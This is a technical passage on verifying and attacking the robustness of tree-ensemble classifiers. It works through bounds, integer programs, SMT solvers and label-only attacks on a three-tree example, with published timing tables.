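Let g1(x1) be the sum of trees 1 and 2, and let g2(x2) be tree 3. The score is then g1(x1) + g2(x2). An ℓ∞ ball lets each feature vary without using up any of the other features' allowance, so an attacker can choose the worst x1 and the worst x2 independently and combine them in one input. The minimum of the sum therefore equals the sum of the minima:

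min F = min g1 + min g2.

Finding the minimum of g1 takes one pass over its thresholds. At ε = 0.08, the pass starts at x1 = 0.42, where trees 1 and 2 give −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. Crossing 0.45 raises tree 1 by 1.1, so the total becomes 0.9. Crossing 0.55 lowers tree 2 by 1.1, and the total returns to −0.2. The minimum of g1 is thus −0.2. Adding tree 3, which stays at 0.3, gives 0.1, the true minimum.

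For T stumps, the whole computation takes on the order of T log T steps, mostly to sort the thresholds. Finding the exact radius takes a few more passes. As ε grows, the minimum changes only when the ball reaches another threshold, so Andriushchenko and Hein try those distances in increasing order and stop at the first at which the class can change. Here the distances are 0.05 and 0.10. The minimum is still 0.1 just beyond 0.05 and falls to −0.5 at 0.10, so the procedure returns the correct radius of 0.10.

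Because this result is exact, it can be used to measure how loose the tree-by-tree bound is on stumps. In the 2019 experiments with ordinary training, the bound overstated the robust error by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the three tabular datasets, but there was no gap on the five image datasets at the one decimal place reported. This is probably because the tabular datasets have only eight or ten features, so many stumps share one, while the images have hundreds or thousands of pixels. For the robust stumps trained on cod-rna, exact certification of the full test set took 69 milliseconds, compared with 6.5 minutes for the integer program.

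The argument needs a box-shaped perturbation set, but the box can have different limits for each feature. It fails for an ℓ1 ball, where a larger change to x1 leaves less room to change x2. It also fails if a tree tests two different features, because the tree's output is then not a sum of one-feature functions. A tree that tests the same feature several times can still join that feature's group.

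### Merging a few trees at a time

In practice, each boosted tree usually tests several features. For such trees, Chen and colleagues merge small groups exactly and apply the tree-by-tree bound to the groups. This removes the conflicts within each group and takes less computation than merging all the trees.

The verifier treats the leaves as points in a graph. It first discards every leaf whose box doesn't overlap the perturbation set, then draws an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. At ε = 0.08, both leaves of tree 1, both leaves of tree 2 and the right leaf of tree 3 remain. Every pair from different trees has an edge except the left leaf of tree 1 and the right leaf of tree 2, which caused the earlier problem.

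One leaf from each tree forms a possible combination if every two of the leaves are joined by an edge, because boxes that overlap pairwise all share a common box. This holds for intervals on a line. If they overlap pairwise, the one that starts furthest to the right starts before any of the others ends, so they all share the stretch just after its start. The same argument applies to each feature of the boxes in turn. The perturbation set is also a box, so the common part includes a permitted input.

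The verifier can therefore replace a combination of leaves with one joint box, whose value is the sum of the leaf values, and treat it like an ordinary leaf. To merge a group of T trees, it intersects the leaves of the first two, keeps the non-empty joint boxes, intersects these with the leaves of the next tree, and so on. Merging trees 1 and 2 at ε = 0.08 gives three joint boxes.

- x1 ≤ 0.45 has the value −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2.
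- x1 from 0.45 to 0.55 has the value 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.
- x1 > 0.55 has the value 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

The lowest value in this group is −0.2. Adding tree 3's minimum of 0.3 gives 0.1, and the verifier certifies the point.

On the next level, the verifier merges T groups into a larger group in the same way, so after L levels each group covers up to T^L of the original trees. The bound is valid at every level and never loosens from one level to the next, so a user can stop whenever time runs out. If the verifier continues until a single group remains, the bound equals the true minimum, but the number of joint boxes can grow exponentially. For trees with 64 leaves, a pair has at most 4,096 joint boxes and a group of four has up to 16.8 million. A small ε keeps these numbers far lower because most leaves are out of reach.

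The method groups neighbouring trees, so the bound depends on their order. If the model listed its trees as 1, 3, 2, the first pair would contain trees 1 and 3, which don't conflict. Its minimum would be −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, and adding tree 2's −0.7 would give −1.0 again. A second level would merge all three trees and recover 0.1. Since any grouping is sound, a user can rearrange the trees to put those with conflicting tests next to each other.

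Chen and colleagues also give a tighter way to combine the groups at the end. It finds the lowest-scoring path through the groups, choosing one box from each so that each box overlaps the next. With the trees in the order 1, 2, 3, the lowest path scores 0.1, even without any merging. In the order 1, 3, 2, the lowest path scores −1.0. It goes from the left leaf of tree 1 through tree 3 to the right leaf of tree 2, which is allowed because the method doesn't check whether the first and last leaves overlap.

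These methods return yes or "don't know" for one fixed ε. To find a radius, Chen and colleagues use a ten-step binary search that halves the interval containing the largest certifiable ε at each step. The search works because a larger ε only adds reachable leaves, so the bound never rises as ε grows. In the three-tree model, starting from the interval 0 to 0.2, the search with the merged bound fails at 0.10, succeeds at 0.05 and 0.075, and then approaches 0.10 from below. The search reports the largest ε it certified, so stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

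### How close and how fast

In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared their certified radii with exact ones from an integer program. The table gives the averages for ordinary boosted models on min-max scaled features. The times are per input and include all steps of the binary search.

| Dataset | Trees | Exact radius | Certified radius | Ratio | Integer program | Multi-level method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
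| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.99 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.86 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.87 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
| covtype* | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.79 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| webspam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.66 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| MNIST* | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.00 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 200 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.86 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s |
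| HIGGS* | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.79 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.81 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |

The method was between 3.4 times faster, on diabetes, and about 3,000 times faster, on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. (For ijcnn1 the paper prints a speed-up of 4.6, but its own times give 46.)

For the four datasets with an asterisk, the exact radius is an average over only 50 inputs, while the certified radius is an average over 500. On HIGGS, 500 inputs at 68 minutes each would have taken the integer program more than three weeks. The ratios for these datasets therefore compare averages over different samples, so the 1.00 for MNIST doesn't prove that its certificates were exact. On the other five datasets, the ratios range from 0.66 to 0.99.

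Even those are ratios of averages, so points with large radii dominate them. A method can reach a ratio of 0.81 and still certify almost nothing at some fragile points. Certified accuracy is a better measure for one particular ε. For a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2. Verification took 12.6 seconds per input, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

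The ratios for the robustly trained models were somewhat better on most datasets, ranging from 0.70 to 1.00. For ordinary models, the path-based bound raised the ratio on MNIST 2 vs. 6 from 0.81 to 0.88 but took four times as long. On HIGGS, it raised the ratio only from 0.79 to 0.82 and took 17 times as long, 22.1 seconds instead of 1.29. Merging more trees also tightens the bound. On a diabetes model with 20 trees, the certified radius approached the exact one as Chen and colleagues added levels.

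A more familiar shortcut is to let the integer program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns it into a linear program. The solution is still a valid lower bound, but on the ordinary models it was only between an eighth and a third of the exact radius. It also saved little time on HIGGS, the hardest dataset, taking 50 minutes per input compared with 68 for the exact integer program. The bound is much weaker than the multi-level method's because fractional values mix the outputs of leaves that no single input can reach together, while the multi-level method checks overlaps directly.

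Fast verification also makes it practical to check many different changes to the same input. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues computed how far each pixel in an image could change without altering the prediction, while the other pixels stayed fixed. Many pixels could take any value. Unlike the usual feature-importance scores, these limits are guarantees, but they apply only to that image and to changes in one pixel at a time.

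### Models with more than two classes

A boosted model with several classes often has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Chen et al. and Andriushchenko and Hein both handle this case by comparing two classes at a time. To compare the predicted class c with a rival k, the verifier takes the trees of both classes and reverses the signs of the rival's leaf values. The resulting sum is Fc − Fk, an ordinary two-class score with twice as many trees. If its lower bound is positive for every rival, the model predicts c for every input in the perturbation set. With ten classes, this takes nine runs per input, and the certified radius is the smallest of the nine radii.

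Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) showed in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that naive one-versus-other reductions can give incorrect results, and they proposed an approximate heuristic for the multi-class problem. Comparing class c with every rival is a sound way to check whether c keeps the highest score, because c can lose only if some rival catches up with it. But a comparison between c and one rival doesn't determine which class replaces c. If a permitted change leads to scores of 1.0 for c, 1.1 for k and 1.5 for a third class, k overtakes c, but the model predicts the third class.

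Verifiers should also compare the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The usual conversion, softmax, keeps the classes in the same order, so this loses no information about which class wins. In their 2019 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani instead apply softmax to the summed minima and to the summed maxima, and argue that the results are valid limits because softmax is monotonic. It isn't monotonic in the sense their proof requires, because raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, if two scores can each vary from 0 to 1, softmax gives (0.5, 0.5) for both the minima and the maxima, but scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, which fall outside those limits.

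### Running the model on a box instead of a point

The tree-by-tree bound is also an instance of abstract interpretation, a technique for checking programs. An analyser runs the program on a description of a set of inputs and computes a description of the outputs. The output description may include results that the program cannot produce from those inputs, but it must include every result that it can, so a property that holds for the whole description also holds for the program's actual outputs.

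*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies abstract interpretation to trees in a tool called Silva. Silva describes the inputs by a box and finds the leaves in each tree that overlap it. For each class, it records the interval of scores in those leaves and combines the intervals across the trees. It rules out a class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest. In the paper's example, four classes have the intervals 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The second and fourth classes can't win because the third always scores at least 5. The first and third remain, so this step alone doesn't certify the prediction.

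For the three-tree model at ε = 0.08, the score interval runs from −1.0, which is the tree-by-tree bound, to 1.2. With several classes, comparing score intervals can give a looser result than the tree-by-tree bound if each leaf stores a score for every class. Suppose one leaf gives class A 0.9 and class B 0.5, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. A scores higher in both leaves, but its interval, 0.4 to 0.9, overlaps B's, 0.1 to 0.5. Subtracting B's score from A's within each leaf first gives 0.4 and 0.3, which shows that A leads by at least 0.3.

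Boxes describe the inputs exactly, because a test such as x1 ≤ 0.45 cuts a box into two smaller boxes. Ranzato and Zanella use this to make their method complete for ordinary trees. For tests that combine several features, which cut boxes at a slant, they suggest other shapes. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also describes a method that translates a tree and a perturbation into a loop-free program and analyses it with standard tools. This method extends to ensembles, where it is sound but not complete.

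When the interval is too wide, the analyser can divide the box and try again. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) formalised their tool VoTE this way in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. A separate checker takes each box and its output interval and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". After "unsure", VoTE picks a tree, cuts the box along that tree's leaf boxes, and analyses each piece.

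In the three-tree model at ε = 0.08, splitting the box once, at tree 1's threshold x1 = 0.45, is enough to certify it. In the left piece, the trees give −0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the score is 0.1. In the right piece, tree 1 gives 0.5, tree 2 gives −0.7 or 0.4, and tree 3 gives 0.3, so the score is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both pieces, which certifies the original box.

VoTE cuts along each tree at most once on any branch of the search, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees. Once it has cut along every tree, each piece has a single exact score, so no piece can still be "unsure". The number of pieces, and therefore the running time, can still grow exponentially.

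## Exact verification: integer programs, logic solvers and graph search

When a fast bound fails to certify a point, either the point is fragile or the bound is too loose. A complete verifier finds out which. For an input x and a radius ε, it answers one question:

Is there an input within distance ε of x that the model puts in a different class?

A "yes" answer comes with such an input, and a "no" answer is a certificate. Binary search over the radius also gives r* to any desired precision.

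### Why many trees make the question hard

Checking a proposed adversarial input is easy, because it only requires running the model. Finding one, or proving that none exists, can be very hard. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT into this problem. 3-SAT asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

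The translation uses one feature per variable, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, and only one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path on which a is false, b is true and c is false. In each tree, the leaf at the end of the false path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and all the other leaves have the value +1.

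If an assignment makes every clause true, the score is m. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other trees together contribute at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. The score can therefore be positive only if the formula has a solution. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5, …) contains every assignment, so a verifier that was fast on every input would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

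The trees in this proof are only three tests deep, so shallow trees can still be hard to verify. The difficulty disappears for ℓ∞ changes when each tree has a single test, as the grouping by feature showed. A verifier can also check some specially trained ensembles in polynomial time, such as those in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023).

### Few trees or few features

Chen and colleagues gave a finer bound in 2019. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes

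min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

time. The term n^K counts the combinations of one leaf from each tree. The other term comes from the graph of overlapping leaf boxes, in which every combination that some input can reach is a clique (a set of leaves that are all joined to each other). A graph of m boxes in d dimensions has at most on the order of (2m)^d maximal cliques, and here m is at most Kn.

A grid shows more simply why the number of features is in the exponent. The thresholds cut each feature's range into intervals, and the score is constant in each cell of the resulting grid. The three-tree model has three intervals for x1 and two for x2, which give its six regions. Adding a feature multiplies the number of cells by that feature's number of intervals, while another tree adds only a few intervals.

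The bound (2Kn)^d helps most when a model has many trees and very few features. With 100 trees of 8 leaves and two features, it is 2.56 million, while n^K is about 2 × 10^90. With eight features, it is already of little use. For the diabetes model of Chen and colleagues, which has 20 trees of depth 5, (2Kn)^d is about 7 × 10^24 and n^K is about 10^30. An integer program still took only 0.061 seconds per input on this model, so exact verification can be practical even when the bound is huge.

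Counting only the thresholds inside the perturbation set gives a better forecast for a particular input. Adding one to each feature's count and multiplying the results gives the number of cells. At ε = 0.08, the box around (0.50, 0.50) contains two thresholds for x1 and none for x2, so there are 3 × 1 = 3 cells. If the product is at most a few million, a program can verify robustness exactly by scoring one input from each cell. Otherwise it can search for cliques, for instance by continuing to merge trees until only one group is left.

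### The integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The formulation of Kantchelian and colleagues describes an unknown input x′ by the tests it passes. When the tests have the form "at most", as in the three-tree model, the formulation has the following parts.

- Each distinct test has a variable p, which is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails.
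- If several thresholds τ1 < τ2 < … apply to the same feature, then p1 ≤ p2 ≤ …, because a value that is at most τ1 is also at most τ2.
- Each leaf has a variable l between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At each test, the variables of all leaves on the left add up to at most p, and those on the right to at most 1 − p.
- The sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its l, is at most 0 if the score at x is positive.
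- The objective is the distance from x to x′, written in terms of the p variables.

Once every p is 0 or 1, the constraints force each l to be 0 or 1 as well, so the solver only has to search over the p variables.

In the three-tree model, let p1, p2 and p3 stand for the tests x1 ≤ 0.45, x1 ≤ 0.55 and x2 ≤ 0.40. Each tree has one test, so the variable of its left leaf equals p and that of its right leaf equals 1 − p. Substituting the leaf values gives the score

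0.1 − 1.1p1 + 1.1p2 − 0.6p3.

At (0.50, 0.50), only p2 is 1, and the formula gives 1.2 as it should.

The distance along x1 depends on which of the three intervals contains x′. It is 0.05 in the left interval (p1 = p2 = 1), 0 in the middle one (p1 = 0, p2 = 1) and 0.05 in the right one (p1 = p2 = 0). The expression 0.05(1 + p1 − p2) gives all three values. Along x2, the distance is 0.10p3. The ℓ∞ distance is the larger of the two, so the program introduces a variable b that is at least as large as both and minimises it:

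- minimise b
- p1 ≤ p2
- 0.1 − 1.1p1 + 1.1p2 − 0.6p3 ≤ 0
- 0.05(1 + p1 − p2) ≤ b
- 0.10p3 ≤ b
- p1, p2 and p3 are 0 or 1.

If p3 is 0, the score is at least 0.1, because p2 is at least as large as p1. So p3 must be 1, which makes b at least 0.10. The score is then −0.5 if p1 = p2 and 0.6 otherwise. Setting all three variables to 1 satisfies every constraint with b = 0.10, so r* is 0.10. The matching input is (0.45, 0.40). Without the constraint p1 ≤ p2, the program would also allow p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which would put the input on both sides of the interval at once. The score would then be −1.0, the same impossible value that the tree-by-tree bound gave.

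Some intervals don't include the endpoint nearest the original input. To fail the test x1 ≤ 0.55, for example, an input must exceed 0.55, and there is no smallest number that does. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore place the input 10^−4 past the threshold, about the size of their solver's numerical tolerance. This makes no practical difference at a radius of 0.10. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses a radius of 0.000152 for a fraud-detection dataset, and an offset of 10^−4 would be about two thirds of that. For such small radii, one should rescale the features first.

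The program can also include facts about the data. If K columns one-hot encode a categorical feature, exactly one of them is 1, so exactly K − 1 of the tests "at most 0.5" succeed. Requiring their p variables to sum to K − 1 excludes rows with two categories or none, and the verifier no longer needs a separate run for each category.

### What fractional values do to the bound

Letting the p variables take fractional values relaxes the integer program to a linear one, which gives a valid but weak lower bound on r*. In the three-tree model, the relaxed minimum is 0.043, reached at p1 = 6/7, p2 = 1 and p3 = 3/7. Tree 1 then outputs about −0.44, although its leaves contain only −0.6 and +0.5. In the real model, x1 must change by 0.05 for tree 1 to output −0.6, and any smaller change has no effect on the tree. The relaxation instead lets the output fall in proportion to the change in x1, so six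 sevenths of the distance produces six sevenths of the drop. The resulting bound is lower than the distance to the nearest threshold, 0.05, even though no tree changes its output within that distance.

With hundreds of trees, these partial changes add up. For Chen and colleagues' ordinary 300-tree HIGGS model, the average relaxed bound over 50 inputs was 0.00035, an eighth of the exact average of 0.0028. Robust training made the relaxation even looser. On the robust HIGGS model, the relaxed average was 0.00031 and the exact average was 0.0084, 27 times as large. On MNIST, robust training raised the ratio of exact to relaxed radius from about 4 to 14.

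Fixing the radius in advance can remove much of the relaxation's slack. At ε = 0.08, x2 cannot fall to 0.40, so p3 is 0. The constraint p1 ≤ p2 then keeps the score at 0.1 or more, even with fractional values, so the relaxed program certifies the point. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also notes that checking whether any input within a given radius flips the prediction may be much easier than finding the nearest one that does.

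Integer-program solvers start from the relaxation. They set one p variable to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, solve the relaxed version of each, and repeat. They discard a subproblem if it has no solution or if its lower bound is at least the distance to the closest flipping input found so far. In the example, the solver starts with a lower bound of 0.043. Setting p3 to 0 leaves no solution, and setting it to 1 raises the bound to 0.10. The flipping input (0.45, 0.40) is exactly that far away, so the search ends after one split.

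On real models, the number of splits varies widely. Kantchelian and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi on a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 to find the nearest input that changes the prediction for each of 100 test images. In 2019, Chen and colleagues found that the integer program took 23 seconds per image on a model of the same size, but 68 minutes per input on the 300-tree HIGGS model. The number of thresholds per feature probably explains much of the difference. The HIGGS trees have depth 8, so the model can have up to 76,500 tests on 28 features, or about 2,700 per feature. The image model can have up to 15,000 tests on 784 pixels, or about 19 per pixel.

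### Logic solvers

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same question as a logical formula. Its tool, VeriGB, passes the formula to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers handle formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic.

For tree 1 of the running model, the formula is

(x1 ≤ 0.45 and w1 = −0.6) or (x1 > 0.45 and w1 = 0.5),

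where w1 is the tree's output. The full formula requires all three tree formulas to hold, each feature to stay within ε of its original value, and the sum w1 + w2 + w3 to be at most 0. An assignment that satisfies it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the prediction is certified.

VeriGB first removes every leaf that no input within ε of the point can reach. At ε = 0.08, this leaves tree 3 with only the output 0.3. The total can then be 0 or less only if w1 = −0.6 and w2 = −0.7, which requires both x1 ≤ 0.45 and x1 > 0.55. The solver detects this contradiction and certifies the point. For models with several classes, VeriGB runs a separate search for each rival class in parallel and stops them all when one finds a counterexample. It also restricts integer features to whole numbers, which avoids false alarms from impossible fractional values.

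Einziger and colleagues allowed ten minutes per input on a 36-core machine. The table shows their results for 200 MNIST images when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255.

| Depth | Trees | Test accuracy | Proved stable | Counterexample | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
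| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The "proved stable" figures are not certified accuracies, because the images came from the training set and the count may include wrong predictions.

Verification was easier on other datasets. On traffic signs, only about 1% of runs reached the time limit, even for large models. For models that predict house prices, Einziger and colleagues checked whether changes of up to 160 square feet in six size features could move the prediction by more than $100,000. All runs finished for models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% timed out for models with 500.

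### Splitting boxes only where necessary

VoTE alternates between computing the tree-by-tree bound and splitting the perturbation set along one tree's leaf boxes. The original 2019 version did not use this bound in its exact search and examined every combination of leaves that a single input could reach. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that version practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features.

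Later that year, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, measured how much the bound helps. For a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 15, trained to predict vehicle collisions, the bound cut the time for 3,000 test points from 576 seconds to 5. They then tested models that recognize handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by one grey level. The times below are for the full test set of about 10,500 images.

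| Depth | Trees | Boosted trees | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 70 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 50 | 316 s | 851 s |
| 5 | 75 | 13,239 s | unfinished |
| 10 | 25 | 293 s | 12 s |
| 10 | 50 | 23,292 s | 7,636 s |
| 10 | 75 | unfinished | unfinished |

Increasing the number of boosted trees of depth 5 from 50 to 75 multiplied the verification time by 42. A few inputs can account for much of the total, and in one long run a single image took 34% of the time. The perturbation set also affects the time. Verifying the boosted model with 75 trees of depth 10 took 183 seconds when only the pixels in a 5 × 5 window could change at once, but never finished when the search covered the whole image.

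Ranzato and Zanella report that Silva, their box-based verifier, can also return a concrete attack when verification fails.

### Best-first search

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) presents Veritas, a tool that treats verification as an optimisation problem and searches the most promising combinations of leaves first. VoTE, by contrast, picks the next tree to split without regard to which combination looks most dangerous.

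A search state consists of one leaf from each of some trees, and the box that these leaves share. To bound a state's score, the search adds the values of the chosen leaves and, for every other tree, the lowest value among the leaves that overlap the box. This sum can't exceed the true minimum score in the box. Choosing another leaf can only shrink the box, so the bound never falls as the state grows. The search always extends the state with the lowest bound.

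For the three-tree model at ε = 0.08, it proceeds as follows.

1. No leaves are chosen yet, and the bound is −0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −1.0.
2. Choosing the left leaf of tree 1 limits x1 to at most 0.45. Tree 2 can then only give 0.4, so the bound is 0.1.
3. Choosing the right leaf of tree 1 gives 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.3, which is also 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the point is certified after a single step. The search didn't need to complete any combination.

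At any moment, the lowest bound among the remaining states is a lower bound on the minimum score over the whole perturbation set. Any complete combination corresponds to a real input, so its score is an upper bound on that minimum. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Veritas was the first algorithm for tree ensembles that could stop at any time and return both bounds. Even if the gap between them is still wide, a positive lower bound certifies the point, and a negative score at a real input shows that it is not robust. Devos, Meert and Davis report that Veritas gave better robustness estimates than earlier methods, especially under strict time limits.

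The multi-class method that Devos and colleagues published in 2024 is an approximate heuristic, so it doesn't replace a complete verifier. Anyone who needs a definite answer can run an exact two-class search against each rival class.

### How run time grows

The most recent measurements come from *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (July 2025), which used the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with the open-source solver SCIP on one processor core. One experiment varied the depth of random forests from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. Verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both. The paper's conclusion calls the growth exponential, but five depths and five tree counts are too few to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth. Using a tenth of the trees reduced verification time by a factor of between 10 and more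 than 1,000.

In another experiment, the study tuned eight kinds of ensemble on six datasets for accuracy and robustness, then verified them. The slowest kind took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest on the same dataset. Boosted trees were generally the fastest, and most random forests took about ten times as long. But tuning gave the models different depths and numbers of trees, so the results don't separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

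The VoTE results are less favourable to boosting when models have the same number of trees and maximum depth. With 50 trees, the boosted model was faster to verify at depth 5 but three times slower at depth 10, and with 25 trees it was slower at both depths. VoTE uses a different search, and these tests covered only one image dataset. The factor of ten is therefore better treated as a result for tuned models and integer programs than as a general property of boosted trees.

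The 2025 study found no correlation between training time and verification time. Two of the random-forest methods that trained fastest took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. If developers verify every candidate model while tuning, verification can take most of the computing time.

### Choosing a tool

Published run times come from different models, solvers and computers, so they don't give a reliable ranking of the tools. The structure of the problem is a better basis for choosing one.

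1. Run a fast certificate and an attack on every point, and keep only the points that neither decides.
2. If the model is a single tree, or if every tree has only one test and the perturbation set is a box, use the exact methods for those cases.
3. Count the grid cells inside each perturbation set. If there are few enough, score one input from each cell.
4. For a fixed box with too many cells, use best-first search or VoTE. Prefer a tool that returns its current bounds when it stops.
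5. To find r* itself, or to include linear relations between features, use an integer program. Start it with the closest flipping input that an attack has found.
6. If the permitted changes involve complicated "if" and "or" conditions, use an SMT solver.
7. Run every counterexample through the deployed model.

Timing a random sample of perhaps 50 points helps estimate how long a full test set will take to verify. The sample average can be a poor estimate if a few inputs take most of the time, so each point needs its own time limit.

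### Reporting a timeout

A timeout means the verifier has neither proved robustness nor found a counterexample. Reports should therefore give the shares of test points that are certified, flipped and undecided, along with the time limit, solver and hardware. Certified accuracy counts undecided points as not certified. If all points are correctly classified, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified share and the sum of the certified and undecided shares.

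In the VeriGB results, a lower proved share doesn't necessarily mean a less robust model. At depth 8, doubling the number of trees from 50 to 100 lowered the proved share from 53.5% to 29%, but the share of counterexamples also fell, from 40.5% to 29.5%. The true stable share is between 53.5% and 59.5% for the smaller model and between 29% and 70.5% for the larger one, so either could be more robust.

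Leaving out the undecided points is no better. For the model with 100 trees of depth 10, the solver proved 15% of points stable and refuted 25%, so leaving out the rest would give a stable share of 37.5%, although the true value could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. The undecided points are also the hardest for the solver, so they are not a random sample.

If the verifier times out while computing r*, r* is known only to lie between the solver's lower bound and the distance to the closest flipping input found. Kantchelian and colleagues had only upper bounds for the boosted model they had trained on evading inputs. Gurobi had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the closest flipping input found within an hour.

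The hardened model's upper bounds were the highest in the comparison for ℓ0, the number of changed pixels. This doesn't prove that it was the most robust, because the unfinished search may have missed closer inputs that flip the prediction. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, its upper bounds were well below the exact radii of the ordinary boosted model, so it was less robust under those norms. The timeout doesn't weaken this conclusion, because finishing the search could only have lowered the bounds.

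## Attacks, and the gap between what is proved and what is broken

When a fast certificate fails to prove that a point is robust, an attack is usually the quickest thing to try, since one allowed perturbation that changes the prediction proves the point is not robust. But many of the best-known attacks find no such perturbation on tree ensembles simply because they need a useful gradient, which tree ensembles lack.

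### Why a zero gradient protects nothing

Most attacks on neural networks compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves.

The gradient is zero at (0.50, 0.50) in the three-tree model, so FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the input unchanged. PGD does the same if it starts at the input. It often starts at a random point in the perturbation set instead, but it then stays there, so the attack is one random guess. Accuracy under FGSM would equal ordinary accuracy at every ε, although the prediction at (0.50, 0.50) flips at a distance of 0.10.

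Estimating the gradient from differences between scores, as the ZOO attack does, can also fail. Raising or lowering x1 by 0.01 does not change the score, so the estimated slope is zero. Raising or lowering it by 0.06 drops the score by 1.1 to 0.1, but the estimated slope is still zero because the score is the same in both directions.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a defence for network intrusion detection, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of classifiers partly because gradient directions computed against trees are largely uninformative. That is correct, but it rules out only gradient-based search. The gradients are uninformative because a tree's output is constant within each leaf, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives this same flatness as the reason XGBoost is highly susceptible to random search on its scores.

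The mistake is easy to make when reusing an evaluation built for neural networks. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network for credit data with FGSM at ε = 0.05, and the area under its ROC curve fell from 0.735 to 0.658. The paper says boosted trees could replace the network without changing the rest of the pipeline. But on boosted trees, its attacks, FGSM and PGD, would either fail to run or, given a gradient of zero, do almost no damage, making the trees look far safer than the network without good reason.

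### From a random hit to the nearest flipping input

Some attacks need only the predicted label. The simplest tries random changes until one flips the prediction, but each try is unlikely to succeed when ε is only slightly above r*. In the three-tree model, about 1 in 21 points of the ℓ∞ ball around (0.50, 0.50) belongs to class −1 at ε = 0.12, but only about 1 in 400 at ε = 0.101. With hundreds of features the share can be far smaller, so most label-only attacks first find a distant point with a different predicted label and then move it closer to x.

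Suppose a random search hits (0.30, 0.35), where the score is −0.5.

1. The changes are 0.20 and 0.15, so this input already proves that r* is at most 0.20.
2. A line search moves from the hit back towards x. The input stays in class −1 as long as x2 is at most 0.40, which is two thirds of the way from x to the hit. The point there is (0.367, 0.40), and the bound falls to 0.133.
3. The hit lies in the box with x1 ≤ 0.45 and x2 ≤ 0.40. Every input in this box has the same score, so the attacker can take the one nearest to x. This is (0.45, 0.40), at a distance of 0.10, which is the exact radius.

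The last step, projecting onto the leaf box, requires knowing the trees, but the other two steps need only labels. In 2019, Cheng and co-authors published a label-only attack that also varies the direction of the line to find one along which the boundary is closer. Here, turning the line until both features change equally leads to (0.40, 0.40), which is also 0.10 away.

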